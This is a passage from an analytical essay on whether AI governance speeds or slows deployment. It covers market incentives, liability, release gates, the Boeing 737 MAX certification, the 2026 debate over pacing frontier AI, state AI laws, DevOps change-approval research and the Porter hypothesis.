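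Now suppose that shops can verify the staged release and see how much harm it prevents. How much they will pay for it depends on how much of the 700 would otherwise fall on them. If their share is 400 and they pay that much extra, the company's loss of 300 becomes a gain of 100. If their share is only 100, because shoppers would bear the other 600, the company still loses 200. To break even, it needs 300 in extra sales, twice what the dashboard brings in. Making safety visible is therefore enough only if the people who can see it would otherwise bear enough of the harm.

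Now suppose the company has to pay for all the harm. The staged release saves the company 900 and costs it 500, so the company gains 400, the same as society, and no shop has to verify anything. The dashboard still earns the company 120, because the company already bore the harm it prevents, and the profit comes from sales taken from rivals. Full liability would get the staged release built but leave the wasteful dashboard in place. The company would drop the dashboard only if shops realised how little it did and the extra sales fell below 30. Real liability is also far from full, since few customers will go to a tribunal over a sum like the $812.02 that Air Canada had to pay.

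### What the slogan adds

The main objection to the selection argument, and a good one, is that nobody in this example claimed that governance speeds innovation. The company turned down the staged release because it would lose 300, and it would have done the same if its directors had never heard the slogan. Even if the delay cost nothing, the company would only break even, because it would spend 200 to save itself 200. Hidden safety and outside harm are enough to produce the result.

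A rule against delay changes a company's decision only when a slow control would have saved the company more than it cost. Suppose a test before release costs 20 and delays the launch at a cost of 30, but prevents 200 of harm, including 120 to the company. The company would gain 70 and society as a whole 150. Managers who do this calculation will approve the test, but those who reject anything that delays a release will turn it down without calculating, and both the company and society will lose out.

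It is not clear how often managers behave like this, and Anderson's account of the software industry gives reason to doubt that it is common. A company that reaches the market early can lock in its customers, and security features that make work harder for outside developers may drive those developers to another platform. In many such markets, Anderson considers it "perfectly rational" to ship on Tuesday and get the product right by version 3. A company that does this for Anderson's reasons has considered the cost of delay and judged it too high. None of the theorists discussed here shows that companies refuse to consider it.

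There is still reason to suspect that some companies reject gates that cause delay without weighing each one. If assessing a proposed gate costs 10, and only one gate in ten would earn the company 70, the company would spend 100 to find it. A flat rule against delay would be cheaper. But the company would then be adopting the rule because of assessment costs, and the slogan would only help to justify it.

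Meyer and Rowan's comments on language suggest a more independent role for the slogan. They write that "affixing the right labels to activities can change them into valuable services." Labels might also lead an organization to drop an activity. Read literally, Vought's instruction would imply that a test that delays the launch no longer counts as governance. If so, the governance team may stop proposing it.

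The slogan might also change the numbers in the table. Shops pay for dashboards partly because they have learned to ask for them, in part from vendors' advertising. Delay is expensive partly because rivals promise instant deployment. If the rivals released in stages too, and delay cost 100 instead of 300, the company would lose only 100 on its own staged release, but it would still reject that option.

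The enabling claim therefore looks like a symptom where a control is expensive and mostly protects outsiders. It is more likely to be a cause where a gate is cheap and would benefit the company itself. If the slogan is only a symptom, companies that drop it will go on building the same controls until buyers can verify more or the law makes companies pay for more of the harm. If it is a cause, directors could solve much of the problem themselves by asking for an estimate of a slow control's benefits before rejecting it. It isn't possible to tell from theory which is more common, though cloud suppliers' decisions about inexpensive protections may provide some evidence.

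### When competition raises safety spending

In the worked example, competition is bad for safety because the dashboard makes money by taking sales from rivals. Nikita Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reached a more favourable result with a mathematical model of an AI supply chain, in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking and damage the agencies' reputations. The provider decides how much safety training to do and negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm then decides how much training to add and how much to produce.

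In Tsoy's model, each unit a firm produces costs it a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β, before the access fee. Here k is the amount of safety data the firm buys, and n is the amount the provider has already used. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's data suit the firm's tasks less well than the firm's own. The cost of accidents that training can prevent is b, β describes how quickly extra data prevent them, and a covers the remaining costs. A firm that buys more safety data has fewer accidents to pay for, so it can produce more cheaply and take business from its rivals.

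Each firm keeps buying data until the next batch would cost more than it saves. Tsoy shows that this generally takes firms past the level that would maximise industry profits, because a firm gains from taking a rival's sales but the industry does not. With five firms whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β set to 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm aims for about 53% more safety data than would be best for the industry's profits. Here the chance to take rivals' sales leads firms to fund training that works, whereas in the worked example it led to spending on a dashboard that did little.

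More competition doesn't always make AI safer. With the same settings, going from two firms to five lowers each firm's target by about 17%, because smaller firms gain less from cutting their unit costs. The provider may also do too little training, since the fees it negotiates give it only part of the benefit.

The result also depends on Tsoy's assumption that accidents harm the firms responsible through lost reputation or penalties, which requires somebody to notice an accident and connect it to the firm. Customers in the model never have to judge safety before they buy. All safety spending goes on training that prevents accidents, so firms can't waste money on an equivalent of the dashboard. This training doesn't postpone a launch, so the model has no equivalent of the staged release either. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that the firms are alike and that AI doesn't let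 one of them drive out the others. The model is therefore a good reply to the claim that competition alone must reduce safety spending, but it has much less bearing on which controls companies choose to spend the money on.

Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers, but an appendix adds it. In the worked example, the staged release avoided 700 of harm to others and 200 to the company. With that ratio in Tsoy's extended formula, the same five firms would aim for only about half the safety data that is best for society, assuming that enough training could eliminate the harm to consumers. If much of the harm would remain even after perfect training, the best amount of data could be lower. Safer agents cost firms less, so firms would use them more, which would cause more of the accidents that training can't prevent.

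Tsoy's results on liability also fit the worked example. If a regulator only moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider charges higher fees and safety spending stays the same. Adding liability for harm that nobody paid for before raises safety spending, as long as training can prevent most of that harm. If training can't, the extra liability mainly cuts profits, and the firms may invest less.

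## The case for controls that can delay or stop a release

Liability and lost reputation punish a company after the harm is done. Supporters of controls that can delay or stop a release want to prevent the harm, and they accept that this will sometimes hold up a harmless product. They argue that some harms cannot be undone, that some fall on people who never agreed to the risk, and that reviewers need the power to delay a release in order to act on the problems they find.

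### The power to refuse

If the refund agent pays a shopper twice, the company can recover the money or write it off, but if it sends a customer's new address to an abusive former partner, no later correction will make the customer safe. When a mistake can be reversed, quick detection and repair may be better than delaying the release. Suppose a month's delay costs $100,000 and there is a 5% chance of a fault that the delay would expose. If engineers could halt the fault after $200,000 of damage, the delay would save $10,000 on average, which is less than it costs. If the damage would reach $10 million before anyone could step in, the delay would save $500,000 on average. The risk of irreversible harm is therefore a strong reason to delay some AI systems but a weak reason to delay many everyday ones.

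A shop that buys the agent can weigh the savings against the risk, but a customer whose address leaks had no choice and gets none of the savings. That customer can fairly object even if the agent does more good than harm overall. Still, lack of consent alone can't settle whether to delay a release, because nearly every useful technology puts some people at risk without their consent, and a delay affects people who would benefit from the technology and didn't agree to wait.

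A safety test is worth more when managers can delay a launch in response to the result. Suppose a test costs $20,000 and has a 10% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise cost $500,000. Managers who can postpone the launch to fix the fault avoid an average of $50,000 in losses. Managers who must launch on schedule spend the $20,000 and suffer the fault anyway. They might still use the result to warn customers or prepare a patch, but a patch comes too late for irreversible harm. This is the most direct objection to the strong form of the claim that governance enables innovation, under which the launch goes ahead whatever the tests find.

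Gates can also delay releases without making them safer, as some approval boards in software companies do. A low refusal rate is weak evidence of a gate's quality, because developers may be fixing faults before review or reviewers may be approving everything.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has one of the strictest gates in any industry, because an airline can't carry passengers in a new model until a regulator certifies it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia less than five months later, killing all 346 people on the two planes. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure spent 18 months investigating what had gone wrong and published its findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

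The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, and a false reading from a single sensor could set it off. In both crashes, such a reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to pull it up.

The FAA delegates much of its certification work to the manufacturer. Some Boeing employees, still paid by Boeing, checked parts of the design on the FAA's behalf. The committee described cases in which these employees knew of safety concerns and did not pass them on. Boeing also withheld the result of a simulator session in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and called the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39%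 of respondents who did this delegated work perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Some of the pressure came from a sales promise. Boeing, competing with a new Airbus, told airlines that pilots of earlier 737s could switch to the MAX without simulator training. It agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots did need that training. This gave Boeing staff a reason to avoid anything that might lead the FAA to require more training. In 2013 they discussed presenting MCAS as part of an existing system, because a new function might attract more scrutiny. This is close to what critics of the enabling claim fear, since a promise of no delay for customers affected what the regulator learned. But simulator time costs airlines money, so they would have pressed for less of it even without a slogan.

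The case also shows that the power to refuse is not enough. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. It issued a warning to pilots and let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them only after the second crash, for 20 months. The FAA had lacked some of the information about the plane's risks before certification, but after the first crash it had both the warning signs and the authority to act on them.

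Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee took this as proof that the rules were flawed, since a compliant aircraft had crashed twice in less than five months. Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps*. One disaster can't show how often delegation fails. The committee itself noted that aviation safety had advanced significantly over the previous two decades, and the FAA was delegating work throughout that period. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that people who can stop a release on a regulator's behalf need protection from the company whose schedule they might delay.

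### The cost of waiting

The best-known arguments for and against controls that can delay or stop a release both come from medicine. Starting in 1960, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies in countries that allowed it, while the United States had few cases.

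The victims of delay are harder to identify. If approval of a drug that would save 10,000 lives a year takes an extra year, 10,000 people die, and few of their families will know that a drug could have helped. An official who approves a dangerous drug may have to explain it to Congress, but one who delays a good drug seldom has to explain anything. Officials may therefore be too slow for much the same reason that companies are too fast, which is that other people suffer the harm.

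A change in American law gives some idea of how much harm delay can do. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, and approvals became faster. Philipson, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the extra speed saved well over 100,000 years of life. Even on pessimistic assumptions, patients lost about 56,000 years of life to drugs that the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons. The old delays had evidently been too long. But Congress shortened them by funding more reviewers, and companies still had to prove that their drugs worked. The estimate supports staffing reviews properly, but it doesn't show what would happen without them.

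Delaying AI would also lead to deaths if AI speeds up medical research. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, acknowledges this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which calls for slower progress. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each month of delay would lead to 500,000 more deaths. But a month's delay that lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 16,000 would save as many people in expectation, counting only those alive today. Nobody can estimate either quantity well enough to settle the argument this way, but the calculation explains why people who disagree about the size of the danger disagree so sharply about a delay of a few months.

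### The 2026 dispute over pacing

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that by June 2026 Amodei was asking for mandatory tests like those for cars, aircraft and drugs, and for the release of unsafe models to be "blocked or reversed". In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation for developers of the most capable models. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test each model, and evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. The government could block a release, or even a training run, that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

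Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help to improve later ones. The aim is to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. The wait would apply even if every test went well, so it mainly gives problems time to emerge. An agency could then extend the wait. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the technology industry, describes the combined powers to test and block as close to a licence to train.

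Anthropic adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days, as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the gap to the pressure to keep pace with competitors and satisfy investors. This fits the selection argument, because waiting puts Anthropic at a disadvantage while much of the benefit goes to others. Yet the company also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that this let it move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. The number doesn't show how serious the problems were, but staff seem to have made use of the delay.

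The delay such measures would produce is uncertain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement in the models from January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day version would postpone it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates this delay. These figures are medians of very wide ranges. Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies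 how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait severely inadequate.

David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump, objects to the whole approach and accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it uses fear of AI to win rules that only it can easily follow. He expects a regulator to work like the state offices that license American drivers, with long queues of models waiting for approval while China goes ahead without delay (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). He also argues that compliance costs would hit small developers harder than large ones (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*).

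Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, and that many of these rules exempt developers with low revenue or modest training budgets. Such exemptions weaken the charge of regulatory capture but don't refute it, since a growing company would eventually cross the threshold. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. But restaurants don't need official approval for each new dish, while Amodei's gate would apply to each new frontier model. Kahn also replies to the concern about China that it already has stricter rules on labelling AI content, but this argument is weak too, because labelling doesn't delay training.

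The House committee had also used the phrase "regulatory capture", but to describe an FAA that was too lenient with Boeing. Sacks fears that large companies will use a strict regulator to keep out competitors, while the committee found that a large company had weakened a regulator's scrutiny of its own product. An AI regulator could have both problems. Exemptions for small developers would help with the first, but only independence from large developers would help with the second. Queues are a separate concern, and the FDA's experience suggests that they depend a good deal on staffing.

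In September, Sacks had made a different point. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, summarises it as telling companies that they don't need Washington's permission to slow down. That is true, and Parekh reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month. Anthropic's choice of 14 days suggests how far a company will go alone, even when its chief executive recommends at least four times as long. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) avoids the conflict by adopting the claim that governance helps innovation, with the subtitle "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". If that were reliably true for each developer, companies would slow down out of self-interest and nobody would need a law.

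Businesses that deploy AI have a more practical complaint about pacing. In SiliconANGLE's *Pacing AI won't solve the governance gap* (2026), Emre Kazim, a co-founder of the AI governance company Holistic AI, agrees with much of Amodei's diagnosis but puts more trust in independent verification. Kazim thinks a market that rewards speed can coexist with verification, which requires companies to reveal more of what they do, but not with pacing, which requires them to do less. Slowing frontier development would indeed do little for the returns company, which could still give an older model unlimited access to refunds. But outside evaluators would need some way to act on what they find, since Boeing's delegated employees had excellent access to the company and still didn't stop the MAX.

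### What the laws require

American lawmakers have mostly chosen documents and audits over a power to delay.

| Measure | What developers must do | Can a bad finding hold up a release? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish safety documents and report incidents | Only if the developer's own framework requires it |
| New York's original RAISE Act | Write a safety protocol; undergo a yearly audit | Yes, through a ban on unsafe deployment |
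| New York's amended RAISE Act | Publish safety documents and report incidents | Only if the developer's own framework requires it |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Publish safety documents; undergo a yearly audit from 2028 | Not because of the audit alone |
| White House accord | Form safety teams and hire outside auditors, voluntarily | Only if the company chooses |

The original RAISE Act came closest to a control that could stop a release. It barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. The ban was still in the act when the governor signed it in December 2025 (Orrick, 2026). Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that later amendments removed the ban and the yearly audit, bringing New York's law closer to California's, which has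 neither. Even the original ban would not have created the queue that Sacks fears, because developers would have judged the risk themselves and answered to the state's attorney general afterwards.

Under the amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the report's basic contents, such as a contact method, the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A release therefore has to wait for the report, but does not depend on a favourable assessment. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Michael Atleson of the law firm DLA Piper called the earlier duty to hold back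 a model until safeguards were in place "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks.

A published safety framework can still delay a release. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so if a company writes that it will not release a model above some level of danger, California can hold it to that. The company may later change the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. Legal enforcement makes these voluntary commitments more credible, but it also gives a cautious legal department a reason to make as few as possible.

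Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can reveal that a company ignores its own framework, but a developer might release several models between yearly audits.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary. Amodei wrote that it advocates steps similar to placing evaluators inside companies. Six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have standards to check against.

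## Whether governance speeds deployment

A fair test of the claim that governance aids innovation would compare companies that differ only in their governance, and measure how soon they deploy and how much goes wrong afterwards. The evidence people usually cite doesn't meet this standard. The closest evidence comes from ordinary software, where researchers have studied for more than a decade what happens when a committee has to approve changes before they go live.

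### Approval boards

Many large companies have a change advisory board, a group from outside the development team that meets every week or two to approve or refuse changes to live systems. Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014) covered outside approval of this kind, using a December 2013 survey answered by more than 9,200 technology workers. In DevOps, the people who write software work closely with those who run it, usually to release small changes often. Teams that needed outside approval delivered changes more slowly and recovered from failures no faster than other teams, and the approvals had a negligible effect on how many changes failed. Teams whose members checked each other's code did better overall.

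The result on failures is weak evidence against boards, because Puppet Labs found no practice, including automated testing, that correlated strongly with the share of changes that failed.

Nicole Forsgren, who worked on that survey, later led DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group now part of Google Cloud. For DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, almost 1,000 people reported how often their teams released changes, how long a finished change took to reach users, how long the service took to recover from a fault, and what share of changes caused one. DORA used the answers to sort teams into four groups. Elite teams typically released several times a day, and no more than 15% of their changes failed. Low performers released between once a month and once every six months, and about half of their changes failed.

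Respondents who needed an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers as those who did not. Low performers made up 12% of the sample. If half the respondents needed such approval, about 17% of them were low performers, compared with 7% of the rest, so most respondents who needed it were still not low performers.

DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It did find support for the idea that formal approval indirectly leads to more failures, because extra approvals slow releases and developers then release changes in larger batches, which are more likely to fail.

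These results come from people describing their own teams at one point in time. DORA recruited them through its own and its sponsors' contacts and through social media, then asked them to pass the survey on. The sample therefore leaned towards people familiar with DevOps, many of whom presumably already disliked approval boards.

The analysis also relies on correlations, so boards could be associated with poor delivery without causing it. Companies with more than 5,000 employees performed worse than smaller ones, and they are probably also more likely to have boards. DORA attributes that gap partly to heavy controls and partly to software whose parts depend on each other so closely that changes are slow and risky. Poor delivery could also lead companies to set up boards, since DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after releases go wrong.

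Under DORA's definition, which also matters for AI, a change fails if it degrades the service and somebody has to fix it. The returns company's agent could turn away shoppers with good claims for a year without counting as a failed change, so a board that prevented this would get no credit for it.

DORA's alternative to boards still includes gates. It recommends that a colleague approve each change before it joins the main code, and that software automatically block certain changes, such as those that would raise computing costs above a set threshold. *The New Change Management*, by the research firm Forrester, similarly argues that DORA studied whether approval should be centralised and never showed that companies can do without a process for controlling changes. In Forrester's own research, sending every change to a board was not correlated with fewer failures or better availability, while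 effective change management was strongly correlated with availability. The second result may be partly circular, because people are likely to call a process effective when their systems stay up.

Together, the surveys support the weak form of the enabling claim. A company that replaces a fortnightly meeting with prompt peer review and automated tests will probably release faster, and there is no sign that more of its changes will fail. But this only supports choosing quick gates over slow ones, while the strong form would rule out any gate that delayed a release, even a quick one.

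Later research mostly supports this finding. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, a separate survey, linked effective change management with automated testing and less manual approval. In DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2023*, teams with faster code reviews had 50% higher delivery performance. DORA's guidance on approvals still relies on the 2019 result. However, DORA stopped sorting teams from low to elite in 2025, according to the analyst firm RedMonk, so its newer figures can't directly confirm or overturn the 2.6 figure. It now describes seven types of team, including "constrained by process", which accounts for 17% of respondents. These teams have stable systems but inefficient procedures and high burnout, and they achieve little.

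For years DORA had found that the fastest teams also had the fewest failures, and it concluded that speed and stability support each other. But DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* found that people who used AI more reported faster but less stable delivery. DORA checked whether the extra speed made the instability less harmful, for example by allowing quicker repairs, and found no evidence that it did. The 2019 advice relies on colleagues and automated tests to catch bad changes, so it needs testing again if AI now produces changes faster than either can check them.

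### A million changes in British finance

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) could ask the companies it regulates for their records instead of relying on people's memories. Its *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) used figures from 23 financial firms to examine more than a million changes made in 2019. About 1.6% of the changes caused an incident, meaning an interruption or a drop in the quality of a service. Firms classed nearly 68,000 changes as major, and 3.8% of these caused an incident.

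Advisory boards were one of the main controls on major changes. They approved over 90% of the changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. The FCA doubted that they were an effective check and suggested that many coordinated changes without really testing them.

Yet firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer ones. Supporters of the enabling claim can reasonably cite this, but the FCA measured how old the arrangements were, not how strict they were. A firm may well replace its governance after a serious failure, in which case new arrangements are a sign of recent trouble. The comparison is also small. Most of the 23 firms had arrangements between six months and a year old, so at most eleven can have been in the older group.

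The FCA's other results fit DORA's only in part. Firms that released smaller changes more often had fewer problems, as DORA would predict. But firms that did more of their development by DevOps methods had a slightly higher failure rate, although the FCA thought the sample too small to support a conclusion. Emergency changes, which go through some checks in a hurry, caused a new incident only 1.5% of the time. This low rate may not mean that the full checks add little, because an emergency change often responds to an incident that is already open, and staff may not have logged a new one when the change went wrong.

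The review measured incidents and did not test whether older governance made firms faster, though fewer incidents should mean less rework. When the FCA asked board members how long a new idea took from approval to launch, most said six to twelve months.

### Approval rates and catch rates

An approval rate above 90% is weak evidence that a board is a rubber stamp. If 1% of changes are bad, a board that stops every bad change and approves the rest still approves 99%. The catch rate, the share of bad changes that the board stops, is more useful. The table compares three boards that each review 10,000 changes, of which 100 are bad.

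| What the board does | Bad changes stopped | Good changes stopped | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops every bad change and no others | 100 | 0 | 99% | 100% |
| Refuses one change in ten at random | 10 | 990 | 90% | 10% |
| Refuses nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The board that refuses changes at random looks the strictest and delays the schedule the most, yet it lets through 90 of the 100 bad changes. The perfect board approves almost the same share of changes as the useless one.

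The FCA's figures give almost no indication of what share of bad changes the boards caught. Suppose the boards reviewed every major change and approved exactly 90%, and each incident came from a different change. Since 68,000 changes went ahead, the boards would have refused about 7,600. They could then have caught anywhere from 0% of the bad changes, if none of the refused changes would have caused an incident, to 74%, if all of them would have.

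A board that rejects nothing all year may be missing faults, unless developers are fixing them before review. A company could measure the board's catch rate by slipping some deliberately faulty changes into the queue and counting how many it stops. It could test the people who approve an AI agent's actions in the same way.

### Twelve times more projects

The most striking figure supporting the claim that governance aids innovation comes from Databricks, a data and AI software company that sells governance tools. Its *State of AI Agents*, released in January 2026, reports that companies using AI governance put over 12 times more AI projects into production. Databricks concludes that governance is a precondition for deploying AI agents at scale.

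The figure comes from anonymised records of how more than 20,000 customers used Databricks' platform, mostly between November 2024 and October 2025. These records don't depend on people judging their own companies accurately, but they cover only activity on the platform. "Using AI governance" therefore appears to mean using Databricks' own tools, such as its AI Gateway. A customer with a strict review board but no such tool would presumably count as having no governance. The outcome is a number of projects, so the figure doesn't measure how long any project took to launch or whether it caused harm afterwards.

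Databricks' customers range from start-ups to some of the world's largest companies, and Databricks doesn't describe any adjustment for size. Size alone could produce the result. In a hypothetical sample, 100 large companies have 60 AI projects each and 100 small ones have two each, whether or not they use the governance tool. If 95 of the large companies and two of the small ones use it, the 97 users have 5,704 projects, an average of 58.8, while the other 103 companies have 496, an average of 4.8. Users then average about 12 times as many projects, even though the tool has no effect.

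The size of the gap also depends on the comparison group. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks reports finds surge in AI agent adoption despite governance bottlenecks* (2026) describes the figure as a comparison with the average firm. In the imaginary sample, the average across all 200 companies is 31 projects, so users would have only 1.9 times that many.

Real companies show a milder version of this pattern. In Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025), 19% of companies with more than 5,000 employees had several generative AI systems in production, against 4% of those with 500 or fewer. The large companies were also more likely to have a person or office in charge of AI governance (62% against 36%). If 62 large and 36 small companies in the example used the tool, size would produce a ratio of only 1.6. So size can explain all of Databricks' figure only if it is tied much more closely to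 buying Databricks' tools than to having governance staff.

Craig Wiley, Databricks' senior director of product for AI, offered another explanation. He told SiliconANGLE that governance tends to follow adoption, because organisations start to worry about it once they have built enough to make them nervous. This is plausible, since the governance tools set guardrails and limit how often systems can be used, and a company with one experiment has little need for either. The same doubts apply to Databricks' finding that companies using its evaluation tools put nearly six times more projects into production.

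Databricks could run a much better test by offering the gateway free to a random half of the customers who ask for it, then comparing how many projects each half launches over the next year and how many it has to withdraw. Failing that, it could compare customers of the same size that had the same number of projects before any of them adopted the tool. Until then, the twelvefold figure shows only that companies with a lot of AI in use also tend to buy governance tools, which would be expected even if governance did not speed deployment.

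### Pressure for speed

Gradient Flow also asked what holds AI governance back. The most common answer, given by 45% of respondents, was that their organisations put speed to market first. Among technical leaders, such as engineering managers and directors, the share was 56%. Lack of budget came second at 34%, and lack of knowledge third at 33%.

Pacific AI, a company in the governance business, sponsored the survey and publicised the result in a press release, which MultiLingual published as *Pacific AI Releases 2025 AI Governance Survey Results* (2025). Gradient Flow gathered answers from 351 people through newsletters, industry partners and online advertising between February and May 2025. People who subscribe to a newsletter about AI governance may be more likely than most people to think their employers neglect it.

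The survey answers are some evidence against the claim that governance speeds deployment. If governance clearly made releases faster, managers in a hurry would ask for more of it. A supporter could reply that these managers overlook the rework they will avoid later. The survey can't settle this because it collected opinions about obstacles and did not measure how long releases took. Gradient Flow's conclusion goes beyond this evidence in two ways. It says nearly half of respondents admitted putting speed before safety, when they had only named an obstacle, and it says suitable governance checks can accelerate deployment.

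The survey gives better evidence about which controls companies have. Three quarters of respondents' organisations had a policy on AI use, but only 54% had a plan for responding to AI incidents and 48% monitored their AI systems in production. Critics of the enabling claim would expect policies to be the most common of these controls because they are the cheapest and most visible, but the same pattern would appear if companies chose controls on cost alone.

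Other vendors have found the same conflict and described it to suit their products. *The 2025 AI-Ready Governance Report* (2025), from the governance software vendor OneTrust, found that 70% of 1,250 IT decision-makers said their ability to govern AI was often at odds with the speed of AI projects. *The Ultimate Enterprise AI Governance Report*, from Zapier, which sells office automation software, draws on 200 technical leaders and practitioners and calls governance the biggest barrier to using AI across a whole organisation. It attributes this to manual reviews, central approval boards and fragmented policies. Both reports imply that governance as companies now practise it often competes with speed, although each company would say that a better kind of governance removes the conflict, which could be true.

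### Porter's hypothesis

Economists have spent three decades testing a similar claim about pollution. In 1991 Michael Porter, of Harvard Business School, argued that strict environmental rules can make companies more competitive. He and Claas van der Linde developed the argument in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995). One of their examples is Raytheon, an American electronics and defence company that had to stop cleaning circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its scientists at first thought this was impossible, but they found a reusable cleaning agent that lowered costs and improved average board quality.

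Porter argues that companies overlook good ideas until a rule forces them to search. Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney objected in *Tightening Environmental Standards* (1995) that companies seldom leave profitable ideas unused for long, so a rule that restricts their choices will normally cost them something. A few cases like Raytheon's fit either view, since Porter and van der Linde could choose the successes.

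In *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997), Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer made the hypothesis easier to test by separating a weak version from a strong one. In the weak version, regulation prompts companies to innovate in some way. In the strong version, the innovation also earns or saves more than the cost of complying. Jaffe and Palmer found that when American manufacturing industries spent 1% more on complying with pollution rules, they later spent about 0.15% more on research and development, with no clear effect on the number of patents. This gives the weak version some support, but extra research spending is a cost until it produces something useful.

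Paul Lanoie and colleagues tested both versions of the Porter hypothesis in *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance* (2011), using data from about 4,200 manufacturing sites in seven industrialised countries. Stricter rules went with more environmental research, as the weak version predicts. That research went with better business performance, but the gain was smaller than the direct cost of the rules, so the strong version failed. In their review *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (2013), Stefan Ambec and colleagues also judged the evidence fairly clear for the weak version and mixed for the strong one.

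This gives only limited support to the claim that AI governance speeds deployment. The weak version of Porter's hypothesis doesn't imply faster deployment, because a company may invent a clever way to comply and still launch later than it would have without the rule. The strong version is closer to what governance vendors promise, but the evidence for it is weaker. Pollution rules also bind every competitor in a country, whereas a company that adopts AI governance voluntarily may bear the cost alone.

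Porter's work is more useful as advice on how to write a rule. Porter and van der Linde thought regulators should set a goal and let companies work out how to meet it, and Jaffe and Palmer treated this as a third, narrower version of the hypothesis. A rule that the refund agent must keep wrongful refusals below 1% of valid claims would give engineers a reason to look for better tests, better data or a quicker way to appeal, while a rule requiring a dashboard would give them little to invent.

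## Whether compliance certificates show which suppliers are safer

A shop that has doubts about the returns company's security will probably ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a supplier's controls. Such reports could help the shop identify safer suppliers, if those suppliers were more likely to have a report, or could make suppliers safer, if they had to fix their weaknesses to get one. But if every supplier turned on two-step login to satisfy its accountant, all of them would be safer and the shop still couldn't use the reports to choose between them.

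### Who decides what in a SOC 2 report

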